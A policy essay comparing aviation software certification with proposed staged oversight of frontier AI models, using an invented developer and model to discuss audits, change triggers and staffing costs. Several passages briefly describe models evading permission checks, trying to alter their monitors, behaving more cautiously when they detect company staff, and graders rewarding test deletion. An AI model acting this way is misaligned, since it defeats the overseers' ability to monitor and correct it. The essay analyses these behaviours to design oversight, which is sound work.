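An authority can delegate many findings, but it makes the final decision itself. In aviation, officials use the final stage review to determine whether a specific version of the software is ready to be part of an approved design. Several proposals for AI would require a similar decision before a model's release. But developers often change models after release, so an AI authority would also have to decide when an earlier approval no longer covers the system in use.

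### What reviewers check at the end

The company has finished its work by the final review. Under the 2003 order, the FAA's reviewers were to examine mainly seven records, including the test results, the problem reports and the accomplishment summary.

The company always submits the accomplishment summary. According to Rapita Systems' *SOI #3*, the summary covers the overall state of compliance, the spare processing time and memory, agreed departures from process, and any problem reports that are still open or deferred. Software can therefore gain approval with known faults if the company can justify leaving them. Suppose the rudder limiter's summary lists two faults. The first is a wrong sensor name on a maintenance screen, which the company proposes to correct in the next version. The second is that the limiter holds its last value for half a second after a sensor recovers. The company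 has to show that the rudder stays within safe limits during that half-second, or fix the fault before approval.

Faults in the company's process can also affect its next project. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), a company that wants to keep using processes built around the previous version of DO-178C must show that those processes have no known deficiencies. The FAA may ask for proof that the company has closed every process-related problem report and audit finding. EASA sets the same condition. An AI authority could likewise require a developer whose monitors missed sessions in one training run to show that it has fixed the problem before starting another.

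Rapita Systems' *SOI #4* describes the final review as a look back over the earlier three to confirm that the company has resolved every finding and observation. Under the 2003 order, however, applicants did not have to resolve observations.

### Matching the product to its records

Reviewers also need to know that the records describe the product they are examining. Besides the configuration index, the company keeps a second index of the tools and computers it used, so that someone can recreate the setup years later. To comply with DO-178C, the company has to show that it can regenerate the executable program from its archived source code.

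Before official tests, an FAA inspector confirms that the company took the right files from its controlled library and that engineers followed the approved instructions for building and loading the program. The inspector then compares the version number and integrity check in the unit with the records. An integrity check is a number calculated from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file changes.

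An AI developer could easily provide an integrity check for a model's weights, which would let an assessor confirm that the model on the company's servers is the one that passed the tests. Rebuilding the model is much harder. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The chips that share a training run may not add numbers in the same order each time, and the small differences that result can grow over several weeks of training. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this slows training somewhat, and a full rebuild would still cost about as much as the original run.

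A partial rebuild is more realistic. An auditor could ask the invented company Larkfield to repeat one day of Tern's training from a saved checkpoint and compare how the two results behave. A large difference would suggest that the records are incomplete. The AI developer's index should also cover the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), the filters, the tools and the monitors, because customers use these together with the weights.

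### The law behind the final review

Companies submit to the final review because no airline will buy an aircraft it cannot legally fly. American law forbids anyone to operate a civil aircraft in air commerce without a current airworthiness certificate, and the FAA gives a standard certificate only to an aircraft that conforms to an approved design.

Aviation law also applies long before approval. A company that wants to fly an unapproved prototype needs an experimental certificate, which the FAA issues for purposes such as research and showing compliance with regulations. The certificate normally prohibits carrying paying passengers and flying over densely populated areas. AI developers in the United States need no equivalent permission to let their own staff use an unfinished model.

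### Amodei's proposals

The best-known call for an AI version of the FAA comes from Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which such an agency would regulate. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Anthropic had previously concentrated on transparency laws because it feared that detailed rules written too early would miss the real risks. Amodei now considers those risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview.

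Under the proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

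This approach adopts aviation's final approval but very little of the staged oversight before it. Developers would have to secure their model weights and report incidents, but nobody would agree on a training plan with them or audit a training run halfway through. The gap is clearest in automated research, because a developer that automates its own research will do so with a model in internal use, perhaps months before it asks to release anything.

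Anthropic (2026) added detail in its own framework the same month. A developer would publish a risk report every six months, taking internal use into account, and an independent evaluator would review it. For enforcement, Anthropic offers options rather than a single design. In one, an agency could act on any of four violations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations
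- the evaluator lacked qualifications or independence
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the violation or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. One suggested safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk, a restriction the FAA doesn't have. The agency would also have to find a violation, and perhaps win a lawsuit, to stop a release, whereas an aircraft stays on the ground until the FAA approves it.

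Amodei's autumn essays move closer to staged oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed the embedded evaluators who have since started work at Anthropic. Amodei wanted slower progress because of AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face break-in. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry.

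The November version would start much earlier in development than June's. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that a developer would assess the risks every time it began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. The government could block either step, as well as a commercial release. This comes close to a planning review, but a risk assessment only describes what might go wrong. An auditor who arrives in week three also needs to know which tests, pass marks and stop conditions the developer promised.

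### Objections to a federal veto

Many critics suspect regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) quotes the analyst Holger Mueller, who detected "the foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market", though he admitted this is difficult to prove. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also favours regulation and would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

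Anthropic's thresholds weaken the simplest form of this charge. Its framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so a small start-up would have no duties. A more plausible worry is that Anthropic would help define adequate testing after already hiring the staff and evaluators that its definition requires. The November principles look less self-serving, because a power to block training would most restrict whoever trains the most capable models. They also have less support. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic, whereas Karpf reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September plan.

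Political misuse is a more serious objection. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) writes that since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. Any official with the power to block a model would work for a president who could fire them at will. Such an official might block a model from a company that had criticised the president, or approve one from a friendly company.

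Anthropic's framework partly addresses this. The agency would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review. These protections are worth having, but they take time. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer could lose its lead even if it won its case within three months.

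Gadinis would prefer an independent standards board, with auditors to check that each developer follows the standard. He bases this on international accounting, where professional bodies set up a standards committee in 1973 that he says was a "club" for a quarter of a century. In 2001 a new structure separated the board from the industry that paid for it. Members became full-time, left their firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, securities regulators have been able to veto only appointments to the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

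A board of this kind would be harder for a president to capture and probably better at writing technical rules, but it could not stop a release by itself. Companies follow accounting standards because the law makes them file audited accounts, and an AI standard would need similar force. In aviation, standards bodies write DO-178C, and the FAA and EASA decide whether a particular product complies with it. An AI authority could likewise take its standard from an independent board and keep only the power to refuse approval. The history of accounting also suggests that the board would need independence from the start, since waiting 28 years for it would be far too long.

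### What the US government can already do

The federal government has already intervened in AI releases, although no statute sets out when it may do so. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 only encouraged developers to share new models with the government about a month before release, SiliconANGLE reported. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls this licensing in practice.

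That description is accurate about the developers' incentives. A company that has watched the government remove a rival's models will probably treat a request to share its own as an order. According to Gadinis, Anthropic widened access to its most capable model in July only after the government signed off. But a proper licensing system also has published criteria, deadlines, written reasons and a way to appeal. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Developers cannot prepare evidence for criteria they have not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether a model was denied approval for safety or political reasons.

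The executive branch has already removed models from the market with a power that Congress wrote for exports, which weakens the argument that the country can avoid political misuse by not creating an agency. A statute that listed the grounds for refusal and gave developers a quick appeal would constrain a president more than the current arrangement does.

Congress may not pass such a law soon. Democrats will control both houses from January, and their leaders have promised to make AI a priority, but Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects Trump to veto anything they pass. Bills from the outgoing Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse unless someone reintroduces them.

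### A release gate and a model already at work

Refusing to approve a model's release does not stop its developer from using it internally. If an authority blocked Tern's release, Larkfield's forty engineers could still use the model, and the company could use it to help develop Tern's successor. A refusal might even encourage internal use, because the company would have no other way to recover the cost of training.

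A release gate can still influence what happens earlier. The authority could refuse any model whose developer cannot produce complete monitoring records from training and internal use, or has not closed the auditors' findings. A developer that hopes to sell its model would then keep good records from the start. This would also help embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that their work may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. But the authority would not have this influence over a company that never intends to release the model.

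For such a model, aviation's experimental certificate is a better precedent than its final approval. The authority could permit forty named engineers at Larkfield to use Tern for repairing programs, provided Tern had no access to outside networks and no part in training a successor. The company would need a new permit to go beyond those limits. The power to block internal deployment, which Amodei proposed in November, would be enough to enforce such permits.

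Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a modest version of this. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models' capabilities. The wait gives evaluators time to find common failures. It does not restrict other internal uses, and because it begins when training ends, it may not cover earlier checkpoints. Larkfield's engineers, for example, start using Tern before its training finishes. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, which shows that a leading developer can wait before a run as well as after it.

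An authority's power to reverse a release depends on how the developer released the model. A company that hosts its model can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall copies of published weights. An authority should therefore ask for stronger evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights than before the developer hosts the same model.

### How aviation handles a change

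Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, and its software may change many times. DO-178C requires the company to analyse each change and re-verify whatever the change affects. Two chapters of the 2003 order set out how to do this, but the FAA has since withdrawn them. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) now contains advice on the subject, but it is not formal guidance.

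Suppose the limit on the rudder fluctuates in turbulence, so the company decides to average the airspeed readings over half a second instead of a fifth of a second. Its engineers first use the traceability records to find the design, code and tests affected by the changed requirement. They check that the program still fits in memory and finishes its calculations on time. Then they look for other functions that use the averaged airspeed, and find that they must also retest the yaw damper, which suppresses side-to-side swings. They also check whether the change reduces a safety margin, since the limiter will now react later when the aircraft accelerates. Functions with no connection to the change keep their existing approval.

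This change impact analysis also determines how closely the authority reviews the change. Under the old order, the company could introduce a minor change without further FAA oversight, but it had to verify and document the change and usually send the FAA a description. For older systems, minor changes included reformatting maintenance information and choosing a setting within a range that the company had already tested. The number of changed lines of code did not determine whether a change was minor. A company could not use the easier route for an older system that had caused problems in service or would now do a different job.

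### Why the analysis fails for AI models

Change impact analysis saves work by showing which parts of a program a change cannot affect, but an AI developer usually cannot show this for a model.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can alter a great many weights at once, and nobody can say which behaviours depend on each weight. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. A developer who tests only the skill it meant to change could therefore miss the most important effect. The experiment used an older model and deliberately bad training data, so it does not show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such damage.

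A new tool can change the harm a model's mistakes cause, even though the weights stay the same. A model that can only draft emails may embarrass its user, but one that can also send them may reveal a company's secrets. In aviation terms, the tool can change the failure condition, and with it the level of evidence the developer needs. Two tools that are each safe enough alone may also be dangerous together, such as one that reads private files and one that posts to websites. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, and a 21st tool adds 20 more.

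The model processes the system prompt with every request, so a change to the prompt can affect all of its work, even though the change looks smaller still. If Larkfield adds "keep trying until the program works", the model may finish more repairs, but it may also be less likely to stop when a permission check blocks it. No traceability record links that instruction to Tern's compliance with permissions, so an engineer who followed the aviation method would not know to retest that compliance.

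An honest analysis of any of these changes would usually show that the change might affect every behaviour. The developer would then have to repeat all its tests, and a developer that changed its prompt every week might never finish them.

Part of the aviation method still applies. Aircraft software often has partitions, barriers that stop a fault in one program from reaching another, and engineers check whether a change weakens them. The permission system around Tern can serve the same purpose. If Tern's account cannot alter the monitoring server, no change to Tern's weights or prompt gives it that access. Larkfield would have to re-examine the barrier only if it changed the permission system or gave Tern a tool that might get around it, so evidence about the permission system stays valid longer than evidence about the model's behaviour.

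### Triggers for a new review

An authority could replace change impact analysis with a list of events that require new evidence. METR found that company safety policies commonly specify when tests must be repeated, including during training and after deployment. Anthropic's framework would require a new public report when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable in a dangerous field than its earlier models, or one of similar ability with materially weaker safeguards. These triggers are sensible, but the developer would decide what "materially" means. A new tool could also meet neither condition, because it might leave the model's test scores and safeguards unchanged.

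Triggers that refer to the change itself leave less room for argument. For Tern, they might look like this:

| Change | What Larkfield must do |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout of the system prompt, with no effect on permissions, persistence or refusals | Record it and include it in the next routine tests |
| Any other change to the system prompt | Repeat a fixed set of behaviour tests first |
| A tool that only reads public information | Test for hidden instructions in what it reads |
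| A tool that can run code, send messages, spend money or reach a new network | Revise the hazard analysis and test the tool with the existing ones |
| Further training of the weights | Repeat all behaviour and dangerous-capability tests |
| A weaker filter, monitor or permission check | Get the authority's agreement first |
| A serious incident, or a new outside technique that gets more out of the model | Review the safety case, and pause the affected use if a main claim no longer holds |

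Repeated tests can detect a change in common failures. If a failure rate rises from p to q, then the number of runs a developer needs on each version is roughly:

7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

To have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the developer needs about 2,300 runs on each version. If the rate doubles from 1 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000. Larkfield could run the smaller test for every significant change to the prompt, but probably not the larger one, so the authority would still need reports of failures in actual use.

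Small changes also accumulate. If ten updates each raise a failure rate by 10%, the rate ends up about 2.6 times as high, but comparing each version only with the one before it would probably not reveal the trend. The developer should compare each new version with the last one that had a full review. The authority could also set a date for the next full review, perhaps six months away, in case nothing triggers one sooner.

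Larkfield would have to classify most changes itself, as aviation companies do, and it would have an obvious reason to call them minor. Boeing left its hazard rating for MCAS unchanged after making the function much stronger. The authority could require a log of every change, with an integrity check for each version. It could also regularly repeat the tests on a sample of the changes that Larkfield had called minor. Urgent repairs need an exception. If Larkfield discovers that one of Tern's tools exposes private files, it should remove the tool immediately and report the change afterwards. It should have to show that the repair works before it restores the tool.

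## Judging whether staged oversight works and what it costs

Before copying aviation's oversight system, an AI authority should ask how much the system contributes to safety and how much it costs. Airliners are very safe, but it is hard to show how much of that safety comes from the way companies develop and certify software.

### What the safety record supports

Defenders of DO-178C often point out that no airliner has crashed because certified software failed to meet its requirements. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, made the broader claim that nobody had ascribed any crash in passenger service to software error. That is no longer true after the 737 MAX crashes, but the defenders' claim still holds because the fault in the aircraft's MCAS software lay in its requirements.

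The narrow claim leaves out near misses and software on the ground. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) gives examples of both. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in one engine, and a second began to fluctuate. Faulty software logic had kept a failing fuel computer in control even though a working backup was available. In 1997, a Korean Air 747 crashed in Guam. A correctly configured altitude warning system on the ground would almost certainly have prevented the crash.

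Qantas flight 72 shows the scope of the claim most clearly. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when its flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

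The aircraft had three units that measured its angle to the oncoming air, and one had begun sending brief false readings, or spikes. The flight computers compared all three. If one of the two main readings strayed from the others, the computers ignored it and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well unless a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. The computers could then act on the false reading.

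The ATSB called this a design limitation. Airbus's peer reviews, safety assessment, simulations and tests did not reveal it. An auditor who compared the code with the intended algorithm could have found no discrepancy, because the algorithm itself lacked a rule for this case. Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992, so the accident is evidence about older practice more than about DO-178C, but the current standard also concentrates on whether code meets its requirements.

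The ATSB considered the accident consistent with the failure rate that the certification rules permit. It judged the effect hazardous, one class below catastrophic, and regulators allow roughly one such failure per 10 million flight hours. This was the only known case in over 28 million hours on the A330 and A340, although one event is not enough to measure the rate precisely.

### Why following a process is weak evidence

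The National Research Council's committee criticised the belief that following a set process guarantees a given level of dependability. It called claims of extraordinary dependability made on this basis "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". The committee accepted that avionics software had an excellent record, but thought this was probably largely due to the industry's safety culture. Much of the standard's benefit might come from encouraging that culture.

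The committee cited a 2001 study by Andy German and Gavin Mooney of software already certified at levels A and B. They found no discernible difference between the levels in the number of remaining anomalies, many of them serious and safety-related. The main extra requirement at level A was MC/DC, the demanding form of test coverage, so the result casts doubt on how many faults that requirement removes. German and Mooney did not compare certified software with uncertified software, so their study does not measure the effect of certification as a whole.

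Security certification shows that a long and expensive assessment can miss the faults that matter most to users. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars on evaluating Windows 2000 under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating software security. The evaluation continued for about three years after the product's release, and attackers kept finding serious weaknesses. For Windows Server 2003, Microsoft analysed likely threats and scanned its code for errors during development. According to the National Research Council, this version had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities of Windows 2000 before it had passed any evaluation. The comparison covers only two products from one company.

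Rushby is more favourable to DO-178B, the version in force when he wrote. He says it seems to work, probably because it draws on experience and people apply it diligently, but concludes that "it is not known exactly how well it works, nor why".

This uncertainty makes it risky to copy individual requirements. Rushby points out that MC/DC can make testers exercise the code thoroughly, force engineers to write detailed requirements, and expose code that no requirement explains. A company that replaced it with another form of thorough testing could lose the last two benefits without noticing. An AI authority would face the same risk if it adopted an aviation rule without working out what the rule achieves.

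### The argument inside DO-178C

Holloway and Graydon's NASA project offers the best reply to the objection that process is weak evidence, because they wrote out the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated. At level D, the argument has two main steps. The team shows that the high-level requirements properly develop what the aircraft needs from the software, then that the executable program properly implements those requirements. If both are true, the software is correct, and it is also safe if the separate safety assessment was sound.

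So the criticism that the standard confuses correctness with safety is mistaken. But the reply to it does not show that the safety assessment is always right, or that each objective is strong enough. Holloway and Graydon also note that the argument assumes complete records, although no specific objective requires a company to show that its software requirements are complete. The missing rule on Qantas 72 was a gap in the requirements.

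Another difficulty is that aviation regulators set tolerable failure rates, whereas DO-178C asks for evidence of correctness. It is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer. Rushby's answer, which builds on earlier work by Littlewood and others, uses the chance that software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. In simplified form:

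chance of failure ≤ chance that the software is imperfect × chance that imperfect software fails

Nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect and require enough testing to keep the chance that it fails below about 1 in 1,000. Aviation regulators in effect assume that any imperfect software will fail, so they rely entirely on a low chance of imperfection. That chance would have to be about 1 in a billion to meet the usual target for catastrophic failures.

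Rushby doubts that certification achieves this. Judging by known incidents, he suggests that recent software fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. Aircraft makers also test whole systems extensively, though they claim no credit for this under the standard. If that testing keeps the second factor below 1 in 1,000, level A may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about 1 in 10,000. These are rough guesses, but they show how ordinary testing could deserve much of the credit that certification gets.

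A frontier model has no credible chance of being perfect in this sense, so the first factor is 1. The conventional software around the model is more promising. Suppose Tern tries to change its monitors in one task in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the permission system has any flaw. If the attempts and the flaw are independent, the chance of a successful change is at most 1 in 100,000 per task. But they would not be independent if the model looked for flaws and acted only when it found one, so the calculation would no longer hold.

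### What else keeps airliners safe

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway explain why the safety record cannot settle whether the standard makes software safer. Engineers who follow the standard may build safe software because they are careful, not because of the standard. The standard has also changed over the years, some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others, and many systems have not flown long enough to reveal very rare failures. At a workshop they organised, several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software even without a standard.

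Aviation has other protections. Critical equipment is duplicated, so a fault in one unit need not bring down the aircraft. Pilots train for emergencies, and the Qantas 72 crew landed within an hour of the first dive. Rushby adds that aircraft makers supervise their suppliers closely and that relatively few companies, most with long experience, develop aircraft systems. New generations of aircraft appear only every 10 or 20 years, which gives the industry time to update its standards.

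Accident investigation may be the hardest of these protections for AI developers to reproduce. The ATSB spent three years investigating Qantas 72, with help from French and American investigators, Airbus, the airline, and the maker of the faulty unit. It never established exactly what triggered the false readings. But Airbus redesigned its algorithm, so one accident led to a repair for every A330 and A340.

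Unlike aviation, AI has no shared record of detailed technical accident investigations that every developer can learn from. Public databases collect reports of AI incidents, and some laws require developers to notify officials of them, but even the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could not examine all the relevant data.

### What certification costs in aviation

Aerospace companies rarely publish their internal data, so reliable figures for the extra cost of level A are scarce. The best available evidence is an old survey by Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999), in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*. They contacted more than 400 software developers, aircraft manufacturers and FAA delegates, and 300 replied. In the results that the National Research Council cites:

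- 75% called the cost and time of MC/DC testing substantial or nearly prohibitive
- 59% said that MC/DC rarely revealed errors, and another 12% said it never did
- 76% acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities
- only 7% thought the available guidance was ample

The second figure may understate the benefit, because engineers who know a strict test is coming may write better requirements and code. Even so, an AI authority should not assume that the most expensive check finds the most faults.

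Some of the cost comes from how a company works rather than from the standard. Umer compared two level A projects and found that the one using short repeated cycles needed 76% less effort per requirement than the one that worked through its phases in order. It also had less than half as many defects for its size. Two projects at one company cannot establish a general rule, and the repeated cycles increased verification work. But the difference is large enough that an authority should avoid prescribing a working method when it only needs a result.

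Certification takes years, mostly because developing an aircraft does. For *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 18 specialists, eight of whom worked with DO-178C. Two of the eight described programmes lasting three to five years, and one reported that assessors visited three times a year on average. Because the assessors work alongside the developers, companies complain less about delay than under the Common Criteria, where a finished product may wait about a year for its certificate.

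Complaints that audits are subjective have some basis. The National Research Council found that one assessor might be satisfied with a completed checklist while another recorded many deficiencies, and the standard provided no way to decide who was right. Authorities responded with more guidance and training. The situation had improved by 2019, according to Ferreira and colleagues, whose interviewees credited position papers, continuous training and annual meetings between assessors from different countries. But some developers still had to teach their assessors about newer methods and persuade them that those methods were safe.

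Holloway and Graydon suggest that the remaining differences arise because assessors have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough when a standard does not explain why it requires something. An AI authority could reduce the problem cheaply by publishing the purpose of each requirement and a few worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable evidence.

### Fitting reviews to the pace of AI

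A four-year aircraft programme with three visits a year receives 12 visits before approval. At the same rate, a developer that releases a model every four months would receive one visit per model. Training runs can be even shorter, so an authority has to time its visits to the runs, which makes its workload harder to predict.

Experienced assessors are also scarce. Ferreira and colleagues found that assessors for the two standards they studied usually had five to ten years' experience. Few people have worked on frontier models for that long, and developers compete to hire those who have. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He adds that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million files can be as useless as none (Krywko, in *Can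 independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

AI auditors also have not agreed on what a rigorous audit involves. Krywko illustrates the difficulty with research that Transluce published in August 2026. Models' behaviour changed slightly depending on who the user appeared to be, and their answers to AI company staff tended to be more cautious. An auditor who tests a model while logged in as a company employee might therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

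A slow process also loses much of its value if the product changes before the assessment ends. The specialists Ferreira and colleagues interviewed already had this complaint about ordinary software, which some companies rebuild daily or even hourly.

### How many people four reviews a year would need

Suppose an authority supervises five developers and reviews each one four times a year, for a total of 20 reviews. The middle estimate below assumes a team of eight, with one person each for training data, environments and graders, training infrastructure, security, monitoring, interpretability, dangerous-capability tests and the safety case. The team would spend a week preparing, three weeks on site and two weeks analysing the evidence and writing its report.

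Each reviewer would have 32 weeks a year for scheduled reviews, after leave, training and work on new methods. Following up findings, agreeing plans and making unscheduled visits would require 50% more people. The authority would also need one manager, lawyer or other support worker for every three reviewers.

| | Lean | Middle | Thorough |
|---|---|---|---|
| People on each review | 4 | 8 | 12 |
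| Weeks for each review | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Person-weeks for 20 reviews | 240 | 960 | 2,400 |
| Reviewers for scheduled work | 8 | 30 | 75 |
| Reviewers including follow-up | 11 | 45 | 113 |
| Total staff | 15 | 60 | 150 |

The tenfold range comes entirely from the size of the team and the length of the review, and nobody has settled either yet. The lean version would be useful, because it resembles the tests in which one or two people found faults in developers' monitors within three weeks. But it would leave several of the eight areas without a specialist.

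The middle version would cost $30 million a year, assuming $500,000 per person for pay, offices and security. That is twice the present budget of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, but less than a tenth of what Accenture and Anthropic together plan to spend each year. Computing for tests would cost extra. Finding 45 qualified reviewers whom the developers have not already hired is therefore a bigger obstacle than money.

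The middle estimate is too low if the authority wants all four of aviation's stage reviews for every training run. Three major runs a year at each developer would then require 60 reviews and a staff of 180. Resident teams of six at each developer, like METR's at Anthropic, would add 30 people. If all five developers reached the middle of a run in the same month, the reviews would occupy 40 of the 45 reviewers. The authority would also then have to postpone other work, make a developer wait or rely on delegates.

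### How to tell a working regime from a ceremonial one

Graydon and Holloway distinguish four things people might mean when they say a standard works. It might limit uncertainty about whether a system is safe, prevent particular known mistakes, make developers more competent, or give officials the leverage to demand changes. Audit methods for AI are still unsettled, so an authority is unlikely to limit uncertainty about safety soon. It could immediately give officials the leverage to demand changes, and outsiders could check whether it had.

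| Sign of a working regime | How it could mislead |
|---|---|
| A finding delayed or stopped a training run | The developer may have planned the pause anyway |
| A published report contradicts the developer on something important | The dispute may concern a minor risk while a larger one stays out of the report |
| The authority refused a plan or required major changes | Developers may submit weak drafts so that they can concede something |
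| Developers fix the cause of a finding, and it does not recur | Auditors may have stopped looking for it |
| Different audit teams reach similar conclusions | They may share the same blind spot |

Some of these signs already exist. METR has publicly disputed the reasoning in an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of a model by at least six weeks, but it made that decision itself, so the delay does not show that an outsider could have imposed one.

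A record without refusals is hard to interpret, because refusals may be rare even when oversight works well. Aviation applicants usually learn of an authority's objections early and correct their plans before a formal decision. An AI authority should therefore publish how many drafts it returned, what kinds of changes it required, and how long each serious finding stayed open. It could do this without revealing how any developer trains its models.

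The authority could also test its own auditors. With Larkfield's agreement, a few people could plant 20 realistic faults in a copy of the company's records, such as a missing week of monitoring or a grader that rewards deleting tests. If the auditors found 14, their detection rate would be 70%, although with so few faults the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If they found only two, the audits would probably miss most real faults, even if they produced long reports.

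To estimate how many real faults go unnoticed, the authority could have two teams examine the same run separately. If one found 12 faults, the other found 10, and six appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 / 6, or 20. Together, the teams would have found 16 different faults and missed about four. The true number missed would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to find the obvious faults and overlook the subtle ones.
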